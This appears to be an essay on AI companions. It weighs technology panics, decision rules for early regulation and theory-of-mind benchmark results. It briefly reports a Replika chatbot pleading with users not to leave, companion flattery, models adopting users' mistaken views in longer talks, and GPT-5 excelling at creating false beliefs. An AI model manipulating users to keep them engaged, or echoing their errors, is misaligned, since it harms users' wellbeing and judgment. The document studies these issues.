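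Zuboff's forecast about advertising has a similar gap. A company can know a lot about someone and still be unable to change what that person wants, which would help explain why researchers found such weak effects. In Lazar's most recent example, some people predicted when capable language models appeared that synthetic content alone would destroy democratic institutions. He counters with an analysis of the 2024 elections that concluded commentators were overstating AI's impact.

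Predictions about social AI can overstate its influence by ignoring the other people in a user's life. An AI companion can learn what its user wants to hear, but family, friends and colleagues may tell the user something different. This argument is weaker for users who have none of these relationships, and reassuring findings about whole populations may not apply to them.

The later research does not fully support the skeptics either. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Literature reviews usually give the trials more weight and often conclude that the concerns are overstated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues question that reading, partly because a trial typically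 changes what a few participants do while everyone around them carries on as before. If a new AI companion changed how a whole class of teenagers spent their evenings, a trial that took it away from one student in each class would miss much of the effect.

Warnings about filter bubbles and advertising overestimated how strongly a technology would affect people, whereas most of the forecasts that Todd scored underestimated how fast the technology would improve. Bostrom's remark about 2050, which Nordmann offered as an example of faulty reasoning, now looks more sensible than Nordmann's dismissal of it. It therefore matters whether a prediction about social AI concerns the technology's abilities or its effects on people. Skeptics have recently often been wrong to doubt claims like "companions will soon remember years of conversation", while alarmists have often been wrong to make claims like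 "companions will make people stop caring about each other".

### Recurring panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, begins with a 1941 study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 by the pediatrician Mary Preston. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The number of radio sets in the United States had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. The director of a child-study association warned that "no locks will keep this intruder out", but many parents today would be very pleased if their children listened to radio plays.

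Orben describes a four-stage cycle that starts when a new technology becomes popular and takes up more of children's time. People connect the technology with a social problem that already troubles them, and assume that it affects every child in much the same way.

Politicians then take up the cause, because standing up to an industry on behalf of children wins them attention and is easier than dealing with problems such as inequality. They leave the search for solutions to scientists. During the 1950s panic over comic books, for instance, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to children's maladjustment. His work was instrumental in getting comics restricted, but adolescent aggression remained a major problem.

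In the third stage, the scientists start almost from nothing because they have little theory to carry over from the previous technology. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general, and only later which content affects which children, and why. Finally, a newer technology arrives, and public concern moves on to it before the scientists have much useful advice to give. Orben compares them to Sisyphus, who was condemned in Greek myth to roll a boulder uphill forever.

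The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has drawn on this history for years. Its podcast hosts interviewed Orben in *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), and their advertisement for the episode criticized "generations of fear mongers". In August 2026 the foundation extended the argument to chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states, attributed them to a reflex that every new technology triggers, and urged policymakers to avoid moral panic.

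Yet Ambrose also writes that recent events, including child suicides, violent shootings and the radicalization of young people, show a clear need for effective rules. The accusation of panic is therefore about which rules lawmakers choose. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans and universal age checks.

Orben's history gives skeptics only limited support. In her account, people stopped worrying about each technology because a newer one distracted them, and evidence never resolved their concerns. Nobody worries about radio now, but that does not show that Preston was wrong. Orben also thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology. She considers it extreme to make companies prove that a product is harmless, but she wants policymakers to act before the evidence is complete, then monitor and correct their policies.

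A list of past panics is also a biased sample, because its compilers pick alarms that look foolish in hindsight. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos companies concealed and obscured research on the harms of their products for decades. Anyone who dismissed the early warnings about those products as a panic would have been badly wrong.

### Telling a panic from a justified alarm

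A lawmaker who has to vote on a chatbot bill this year must do so without knowing whether the concerns will prove justified. The strength of public feeling is a poor guide, since people can be frantic about one real danger and calm about another. Motives don't settle much either, because politicians gain attention by raising an alarm and companies gain time by calling it a panic.

A more useful test is how specific the claim is. Orben asks researchers to study a distinctive use of a technology instead of the technology as a whole, and to say whom it affects, over what period and by how much. They should also consider whether cause and effect might run the other way. "AI companions make teenagers lonely" meets almost none of these requirements, and lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out AI companions. A better claim would be that isolated teenagers whose AI companion discourages them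 from logging off spend two fewer hours a week with friends six months later. Researchers could test that claim, and if it were true, a company would know which feature to change.

A concern is also less credible if no evidence could allay it. By 1961 researchers had published important studies showing that television did not make children more aggressive, but television's critics did not change their minds. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals against minimizing television's effects merely because straightforward, statistically validated research was missing.

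The editorial's advice would be more reasonable if researchers had never had a proper chance to look for evidence, and Orben has since emphasized how often this happens. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in *Science* that technology companies leave safety research to poorly funded outsiders, obstruct their access to data, and then cite the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers start testing remedies before anyone has proved that a product causes harm. The evidence threshold would be lower for a company that obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests.

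This is compatible with Orben's earlier work, since testing a remedy commits a society to much less than banning a product. It also suggests that finding little evidence of a particular harm would strongly support the skeptics if independent researchers had looked for it with good access to companies' data, but would mean almost nothing if nobody could look. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, discuss a further bias that arises because some impacts are easier to measure than others. Hours of use, for example, are easier to measure than a gradual loss of interest in other people.

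### Lazar's technological horizon

Lazar wants ethicists to avoid the mistakes of earlier forecasters by looking for hazards within the "technological horizon", which covers plausible extensions of present AI systems under present institutions. He argues that almost anything could follow from an imagined AI system unrelated to today's, and that nobody can study or redesign such a system. He adds that if we also let laws, markets and customs vary freely, we have to invent a whole society before we can ask what AI would do to it.

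Lazar's main example is AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Agents might stall for years because they are unreliable, come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. In each case, he notes, they will arrive in an economy dominated by large platform companies. Since agents extend the reach of whoever directs them, he expects them to create pressure toward further concentration of power, though other forces might counteract it.

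This approach avoids determinism, because people can reduce a hazard. The warning about filter bubbles would have held up better in this form, because "a system that rewards agreement makes isolation more likely" can be true even though most people do not live in bubbles.

Claims about hazards are as hard to refute as warnings that are credited with preventing harm that never came. Someone making such a claim could make it testable by predicting, for example, how much longer people will talk to an AI companion that remembers them than to one that does not.

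Dependence on AI companions is a near-term concern. It requires a system with a good memory and a warm manner, and a company that profits when people keep talking, all of which already exist. Flattery is also a near-term concern, as is pleading with users to stay, which a Replika chatbot has already done.

Suleyman's warning about seemingly conscious AI is partly justified. The systems he describes are plausible extensions of current ones, and it is reasonable to describe a product that claims to suffer as a hazard. But his prediction of political division over AI rights depends on how political parties, courts and the public react, which we cannot predict from the technology.

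Companions will probably get better at inferring moods, and under present commercial incentives a company might use those inferences to sell products or promote a candidate. That worry is reasonable, but the worry that a companion could change its user's opinions at will is exaggerated. It assumes that inferring people's moods gives control over their opinions, and a similar assumption about targeted advertising proved wrong. Companions do have advantages over advertisements, including months of conversation and often the user's trust, so the research on advertising can't rule out a stronger effect.

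Akbulut and colleagues' worry that people in general will put less effort into their relationships with each other is the hardest to classify. The technology behind it is familiar, but the prediction covers a whole society over many years, and it concerns changes in social habits, which Lazar's method holds roughly constant. An ethicist can still use the method to examine part of the worry by asking about individuals, for instance whether people who talk to an AI companion every day see less of their friends a year later. If they do, a wider change becomes more plausible, although other people might respond by making more effort to keep in touch.

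Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming nearly every sector of society lies within the horizon, assuming that it will resemble current systems and arrive in a society much like the current one. AI with fully human social abilities could well resemble current systems, since developers would probably build it from language models. Society is less certain to be much the same by then. If hundreds of millions of people had already spent a decade with less capable companions, society would have different habits and perhaps different laws, and warnings written for the society of 2026 might not fit it.

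## How to weigh acting now against waiting

Advocates of early action concede that the long-term harms of social AI are hypothetical, and many skeptics accept that some of them could happen. Both sides therefore have to choose without knowing whether the harm will come. One way to choose is to compare the expected losses from acting now and from waiting, multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Without good estimates, this comparison can't settle the dispute, but it shows which disagreements would change the decision.

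### A rule for choosing

One possible harm is widespread emotional dependence, in which people rely on AI companions for emotional needs in place of other support and find it hard to stop. Let H be the size of the harm and p the chance that it happens if nobody acts.

A government could restrict some feature of companions now. It would pay a cost, a, whether or not the harm was ever coming, and it would prevent a share of the harm, e. The expected cost of acting early is the cost of the measure plus the expected harm that remains:

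a + p(1 − e)H

A government that waits pays nothing unless the harm appears. It then pays b to correct the problem and prevents a share f, which will probably be smaller than e because some people have already become dependent. The expected cost of waiting is:

p[b + (1 − f)H]

Acting early is better when the first total is smaller than the second. Subtracting p(1 − e)H from both leaves this rule:

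a < p[b + (e − f)H]

The right-hand side is the expected saving from acting early. It equals the cost of a late correction plus the extra harm prevented, all multiplied by the chance that there is any harm to prevent. Its terms can represent both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. If technologies become hard to change, b is large and f is small, which favors acting early. If nobody can foresee a young technology's effects, early rules will often miss their target, so e is small too.

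For a harm that is already happening, p is 1, and early action is worthwhile unless it is very expensive or ineffective.

The rule can be illustrated with made-up numbers, since nobody has measured the real values. Suppose widespread dependence would do 100 units of harm, and let p be the chance that it happens. Acting early loses 5 units whether or not it happens, and prevents 60% of the harm. Waiting loses nothing unless dependence becomes widespread, but correcting it then loses 15 units and prevents only 30% of the harm. The expected loss is 5 + 40p for acting early and 85p for waiting, so acting early is better if p is above 5/45, or about 0.11. Someone who puts p at one in five should therefore act now, and someone who puts it at one in twenty should wait, even if they agree about everything else.

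Early rules can also target the wrong cause. Suppose lawmakers stop AI companions from claiming to have feelings, but dependence turns out to come mostly from their memory and constant availability. If the rule prevents only 35% of the harm, the expected loss from acting early is 5 + 65p, where p is the probability of the harm, and acting early is better than waiting only when p is above 0.25. In this example, uncertainty about the rule's effectiveness matters as much as uncertainty about whether the harm will occur.

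### Staged measures

A third option, between a full restriction and doing nothing, is for governments to act in stages. They would take inexpensive steps now and prepare stronger ones that would take effect only if specified evidence emerged. For instance, a regulator could pay for independent studies of heavy users and draft a limit on features that discourage people from logging off. It could announce that the limit will take effect if the studies find that those features lead people to withdraw from their friends.

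Suppose the preparation costs 1 now, the stronger measures cost 8 later if they are needed, and the two together prevent half the harm. The expected cost is then 1 + p(8 + 50), or 1 + 58p. If e is again 0.6, this approach has a lower expected cost than both alternatives when p is between about 0.04 and 0.22.

| Chance of harm (p) | Act early (5 + 40p) | Wait (85p) | Staged (1 + 58p) |
|---|---|---|---|
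| 0.02 | 5.8 | **1.7** | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | **6.8** |
| 0.20 | 13.0 | 17.0 | **12.6** |
| 0.30 | **17.0** | 25.5 | 18.4 |

The staged option does well at middle values of p because it commits little money before the evidence arrives and still allows a better response than waiting without preparing. If the early rule prevents only 35% of the harm, the staged option beats it at every value of p. But these results assume that preparation helps. If the staged measures prevented less than 32% of the harm, they would not be the best choice at any value of p.

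The response at each stage should depend on the strength of the evidence. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence controls.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares similar choices for a company considering AI, which can deploy it at once, pay a limited amount for a pilot, or wait. A pilot is worth paying for only if it improves what the company can do when it decides later. The paper repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions isn't automatically an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses and a real choice when the time comes. A regulator that publishes a threshold for action but has no legal power to act on it doesn't meet the first condition.

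Both sides have reasons to distrust staging. An advocate of early action may expect companies to dispute the evidence until it is too late. A skeptic may expect the stronger rule to arrive whatever the evidence shows, or worry that the prospect of it will discourage useful products. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. But *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that regulation would benefit companion companies by reducing legal uncertainty. A clearly stated threshold would probably cause less uncertainty than a vague threat to regulate.

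### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

The rule above treats p as fixed, but people may learn more about a risk while they wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows how the prospect of learning should affect a choice that cannot be undone. Its example is a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cutting. If they preserved the forest, they could still log it later, but they could not undo the logging. Preserving it therefore has an additional benefit called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

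*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument as a two-period model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logging a forest would be worth 10 in the second period, and that recreation would be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. Recreation is worth 8 on average, so planners who go by the averages will log and gain 10. Planners who wait to find out what recreation is worth will log if it is worth 0 and preserve the forest if it is worth 16, gaining 13 on average. The option value is the difference, 3. Preserving the forest for now is therefore better unless logging it immediately would bring in over 3 more during the first period than preserving it would.

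In general, for logging value L and recreation value R, with E standing for the average over what might happen:

option value = E[max(L, R)] − max(E[L], E[R])

This is never negative, because someone who knows the answer can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess. It is zero if nobody learns anything by waiting, or if what they learn could not change the decision.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no dislike of risk.

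Harm that would be hard to undo is a reason to restrain social AI early. If teenagers who relied on companions never fully developed the skills that friendship requires, a later ban could not give them those years back. But a rule and its effects can also be hard to undo. A law without an expiry date may stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone, and a company that has closed a product and dismissed its staff may never rebuild it. In such cases, the same reasoning favors waiting before imposing the rule.

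*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows that irreversible costs favor waiting, while irreversible damage favors acting now. If a regulation forces power stations to install equipment that removes pollution, society can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless. But if the regulation would prevent permanent damage, any damage done during a delay can't be undone. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects. In Pindyck's basic model, where society can never recover any of the policy's cost, uncertainty raises the level of damage at which the policy becomes worthwhile. If estimates of the damage vary by about 20% a year with no overall trend, and the discount rate is 4%, uncertainty doubles that level.

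A critic of early action could use this result to argue against an expensive ban, but it is a weak argument against a measure that a company can drop at almost no cost. Option value therefore supports Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct, especially when the harm is hard to undo.

### How people learn about the harm

Waiting is useful only if it produces information in time. In a climate-policy exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best choice if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden change favor early action. With social AI, the choice depends on how quickly researchers can detect dependence compared with how quickly people become dependent.

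Economists disagree about how society learns of a technology's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it learns over time, however many people use the technology. They also assume that some industries may be unable to give the technology up after a disaster. Their example is schools, which may be unable to withdraw language models even if it becomes clear that students learn less. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up only when a disaster looks unlikely. When regulators can't set a different tax for each industry, they may do well to ban the technology at first where it could do the most harm. A comparable policy for social AI would restrict new features for children before restricting them for adults.

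Gans objects that some harms become visible only through use. In his model, faster adoption can therefore be safer, because it reveals problems sooner. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 60% chance that it also does damage of 2 in each period. Adopting it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But if adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, society can abandon it when it is and keep it when it isn't. There is then a 40% chance of a second benefit of 1, worth 0.9 today because it comes later. This adds 0.36 on average, which outweighs the initial loss. If society could not abandon the technology, the second period would also bring an expected loss, and adoption would not be worthwhile.

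Gans's argument works better for new features than for social AI as a whole. Millions of people already use chatbots for comfort, so researchers could study dependence without waiting for more users if they had access to companies' data and enough time to follow the same people. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, applies a similar test to calls for a pause in AI development: the case for pausing depends on whether researchers can learn about the harms during the pause.

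In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They consider a company that knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology but may not care about all the harm it does to others. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows privately and however much of the harm it ignores. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

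Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is the strongest theoretical support for staged release. A regulator could apply it to social AI by letting a company offer a new kind of companion to 10,000 people, then to more if those users were doing well a year later. The year matters because, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note, some side effects take time to appear, so a larger trial can't replace a longer one. However, the regulator in their model cares only about society's welfare, while real regulators also face lobbying and elections, which could lead them to raise the cap on users too soon or keep it too low.

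### Precaution and its risks

Advocates of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which is roughly "better safe than sorry." Sunstein distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a weak version. It states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. A strong version calls for regulation whenever a harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration leans toward the strong version because it places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

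In terms of the cost rule, the weak principle means only that p need not be close to 1 before anyone acts. The strong principle makes p almost irrelevant, because any plausible chance of harm is enough reason to act.

Sunstein accepts the weak precautionary principle but rejects the strong one because regulation creates risks of its own. Requiring long tests of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but denies other patients drugs that would have saved them. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A principle that forbids every risky choice would forbid regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because losses trouble them more than missed gains of the same size.

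The most obvious risk of precaution with social AI is that people lose companionship they value. A strict rule could deprive a housebound person of the only conversation they have most days. Some participants in *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of whether young adults accept love between humans and AI, wanted ethical guidelines and government oversight but warned that too much interference would make these relationships feel unnatural. Their comments show that users care about the freedom to form such relationships, but don't show how much good the relationships do. Restrictions could also push users from commercial companions to models run by hobbyists, which have fewer safeguards.

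These losses belong in a, the loss from acting early. If the companionship lost under the illustrative rule were worth 10, a would rise from 5 to 15, and acting early would be better than waiting only if p were above one in three. The size of the loss depends heavily on which rule is adopted. Banning AI companions would remove most of their benefits, while forbidding them to plead with a user who wants to log off would probably remove very few.

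In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs argues that the strong principle shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to investigate the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. Sachs replies to critics that the principle still allows some risk and takes account of trade-offs. This is a good argument for making AI companies study dependence, since they hold the records of how people use their products. But the effect of such a rule depends on what companies would have to prove. A company could use a year-long trial to show that a feature does not make most users more isolated. Requiring proof that companions will never weaken friendship across a whole society would amount to a ban, because no company could provide it.

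### What the model leaves out

The cost rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Companies and satisfied users would bear most of the losses from an early restriction, while the harm from waiting would fall on people who become dependent and on their families. Someone might reasonably accept greater total losses to protect children or people in crisis.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies can adopt a risky technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In the illustrative example, suppose a company paid the full cost of either measure but bore only a tenth of the harm. It would gain by acting early only if p were above about 0.28, whereas society would gain if p were above 0.11. Between those values, a company that considered only its own costs would wait when it should act.

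The model also puts every loss on one scale. Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that this can misrepresent what people care about, because they do not value a friendship the way they value money. A legislator may still have to compare lost revenue with lost friendships, but should not treat the resulting number as a measurement.

The rule uses a single value of H, but the harm could be anywhere from mild to disastrous. Many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcomes. Sunstein observes in his earlier paper that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. People with that attitude would act early at a lower value of p than the rule gives.

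Despite these omissions, the rule helps identify what evidence would change the decision. How close AI is to human-level social cognition affects p for harms that only more capable systems could cause, but not for harms that require little social skill. Court cases and studies of users help estimate H, and p for existing products. The values of b and f depend on whether people's attachment to companions makes late correction harder, and a and e depend on whether lawmakers can write useful rules before they know what future companions will be like.

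## How close current systems are to human-level social cognition

People who propose waiting until AI reaches human-level social cognition assume that it has not done so yet. The best models now do better than the human participants in the same studies on some tests of theory of mind, but on other tests they make mistakes that most adults would usually avoid. Whether AI has reached human level therefore depends on which ability researchers test and how they test it.

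### The first dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve false-belief tasks like the one about Sally's sandwich. In an early draft, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 95%. In the version published in 2024, he counted a task as solved only if the model answered every variation of it correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. By that measure GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

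The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one original task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. He argued that researchers should be skeptical by default and give such failures more weight than a high average score.

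*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on several kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognizing false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at spotting a faux pas, such as a guest insulting curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the guest did not know, but avoided drawing firm conclusions that the story did not state. A test can therefore understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them.

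### Reasoning models

Since then, developers have released reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) tested whether these models still fail on stories altered as Ullman's were. It used new stories written on the same principles, because the models might have seen Ullman's during training. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude that can run with or without reasoning. Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions with reasoning and on 4 without it.

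Almost every model still failed on two of the alterations. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu would see it when he returned. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They think reasoning helps models apply existing abilities more reliably, but doubt that it gives them a new way of understanding minds.

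Reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, February 2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on three sets of questions. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, were already fairly old. The reasoning models did better in every comparison on one set and worse in every comparison on another. The third set, HiToM, includes questions about long chains of belief, such as what one character thinks another thinks a third believes. On these questions, o3's accuracy fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69% at its highest.

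DeepSeek R1 did much better on HiToM when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that it had been looking for the most plausible option instead of working out an answer from the story. Some of the apparent harm from long reasoning may also come from how the researchers ran the tests. R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of the 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) to which the researchers limited output where they could. Some answers may therefore have been cut off rather than badly reasoned.

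### Acting on what someone believes

Human-level social cognition requires predicting what people will do as well as identifying what they believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behavior to 63.2%, so part of the problem was that it did not use what it had already inferred. The study tested only three fairly small models, and the gap may be much smaller in leading ones.

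Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to create beliefs in characters instead of recognizing them. In their version of the Sally-Anne task, the model has to give Sally a false belief. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it cannot persuade anyone by talking. For example, to make a hotel guest falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model could put the clock there while the guest watches, send the guest out and then move the clock. Harder tasks combined several goals or concerned one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

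In a study by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time across 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people on tasks involving false beliefs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and two older Claude models did worse. GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the setting of a problem changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. Models and people both found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but GPT-5 was still better than people at creating false beliefs.

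Models have made similar progress in strategy games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 251 people. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by anticipating the employer, who is also adapting to the employee. GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game and better than them at rock, paper, scissors. In the example from Riemer and colleagues, earlier models correctly predicted that their opponent would play rock but still failed to play paper.

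The wording of the instructions can also make a large difference. GPT-4.1 did much worse than people in the employment game but matched them when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

In all these tasks, the model starts with most of the information it needs. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), tested whether a model can ask for that information. The players, who were either people or OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to get a computer-controlled character to choose a particular proposal by revealing some facts and withholding others. When players could see what the character knew and wanted, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. People did better than o1-preview, by 11 percentage points, when players had to find this out through conversation.

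People asked about everything the character knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no language model tested did so in more than 23%. The models included o1-preview, which dates from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions. The ability to ask is still relevant to AI companions, because users don't start by listing what they believe and want.

### Seeing what others see

People also learn about each other from what they can see and how they move. In August 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave two visual tests from psychology to nine models that process both images and text (*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*). The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

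In the Director Task, the model is shown a table with a small, a medium and a large block. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a screen blocks the director's view of the large block. The director asks the model to move the largest block. The correct choice is the medium one, because the director cannot know about the large one. Choosing the large block is a self-centered error, since it assumes the director sees everything shown to the model.

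Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made this error on 78% of trials. Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in one, and the other seven models were never right. Yet the models answered correctly 71% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see. The seven models that the researchers retested also chose correctly when there was no screen, so they could compare the blocks and follow the instruction. They failed mainly to act on the director's point of view. When the researchers asked what the director could see before asking which block to move, accuracy on the move rose from 12% to 59%, although GPT-5.4 still got every scene wrong.

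Adults make self-centered errors too. In an earlier study with real objects, adults reached for the wrong one 24% of the time and young children 52% of the time.

The second test uses silent animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle coaxes or mocks the other. In the rest, one chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. Most adults describe the coaxing and mocking in terms of what the triangles want or think. The nine models saw each animation as a grid of 16 numbered frames and described what was happening. Three other models rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, on a scale from 0 to 5. For the coaxing and mocking clips, the nine models averaged 2.3 and the best scored 3.1, compared with a published average of 4.3 for typical adults.

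This is weaker evidence than the Director Task, because the people watched moving films and human raters scored their answers. When the researchers reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, their scores barely changed, which suggests the models were not following the motion.

None of the nine models was closest to typical adults on both tests, partly because of how Zhang and colleagues measured closeness. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no errors on the Director Task, which made it less like a typical adult by this measure. On the triangles test, however, it fell well short of adults.

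*SocialReasonBench* (2026), which uses questions about video stories, also found that models were uneven, generally doing better at recognizing intentions and predicting behavior than at working out how events might have gone differently. People scored between about 85% and 93% on the seven kinds of reasoning tested. The strongest model tested was Gemini 3 Pro, so these results also predate the current generation of models.

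### Newer models and more realistic tasks

An AI companion rarely sees the events its user talks about, and usually hears only one side of the story. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 models in this situation. The researchers simulated episodes in which, for example, a colleague either supports or secretly undermines the user. The simulated user then describes what happened, and the assistant has to infer the colleague's motive. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the motive.

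The models included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5. None identified the motive from the user's first message more than 81% of the time, compared with 88% for a majority vote of ten people. The best model might still match an individual, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. The two Claude models also lost marks by declining to name a motive in more than a third of cases, though a friend who had heard only one side might sensibly do the same.

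More worryingly, users' opinions swayed the models. Some leading models were almost always right when they saw the events directly, less accurate when they relied on the user's account, and even less accurate when the user leaned toward the wrong explanation. Longer conversations did not reliably help, because they gave a model more chances to ask questions but also more chances to adopt the user's view. A user who wrongly suspects a friend of betrayal could therefore become more certain after a long talk with an AI companion.

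In November, *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested some of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model controlled a robot in simulated households over a week. In one of the 750 scored episodes, a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée. When she asks about it, the robot has to keep the secret without hinting at it or lying.

All the leading models did worst in households where several people made competing requests. They were generally good at recalling what someone had told them but weaker at reasoning about what someone believed. Each episode had one appropriate outcome, which is rarely true in real households, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could manage a household as well as a person.

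### Doubts about the tests

A common concern is that models have already seen the test questions. The Sally-Anne task appears in so many books and papers that a model could have learned the answer, and even a new story may have a familiar plot. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a game meant to avoid this problem. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they must choose the same word without communicating.

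Suppose one player is a baker, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "rake", "herbs" and "house". If both know each other's profession, they should choose "herbs", which relates to both professions. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "rake", because the gardener has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, they should choose "house", the everyday word.

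Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models, which were generally smaller, gave the expected answer only about 20% to 30% of the time in the second situation. Because the game was new, memorized answers can't easily explain Gemini's success. But the weaker models' results are some reason to distrust high scores on familiar tests.

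Another objection is that most tests use only text. A written story states who left the room, but a person at a party has to notice it. Results on the Director Task suggest that a model that understands stories well may not understand scenes as well. This limitation is serious for a household robot but less so for AI companions, which mostly exchange written messages with their users. A model that cannot interpret moving triangles might still notice that someone's messages have become unusually short.

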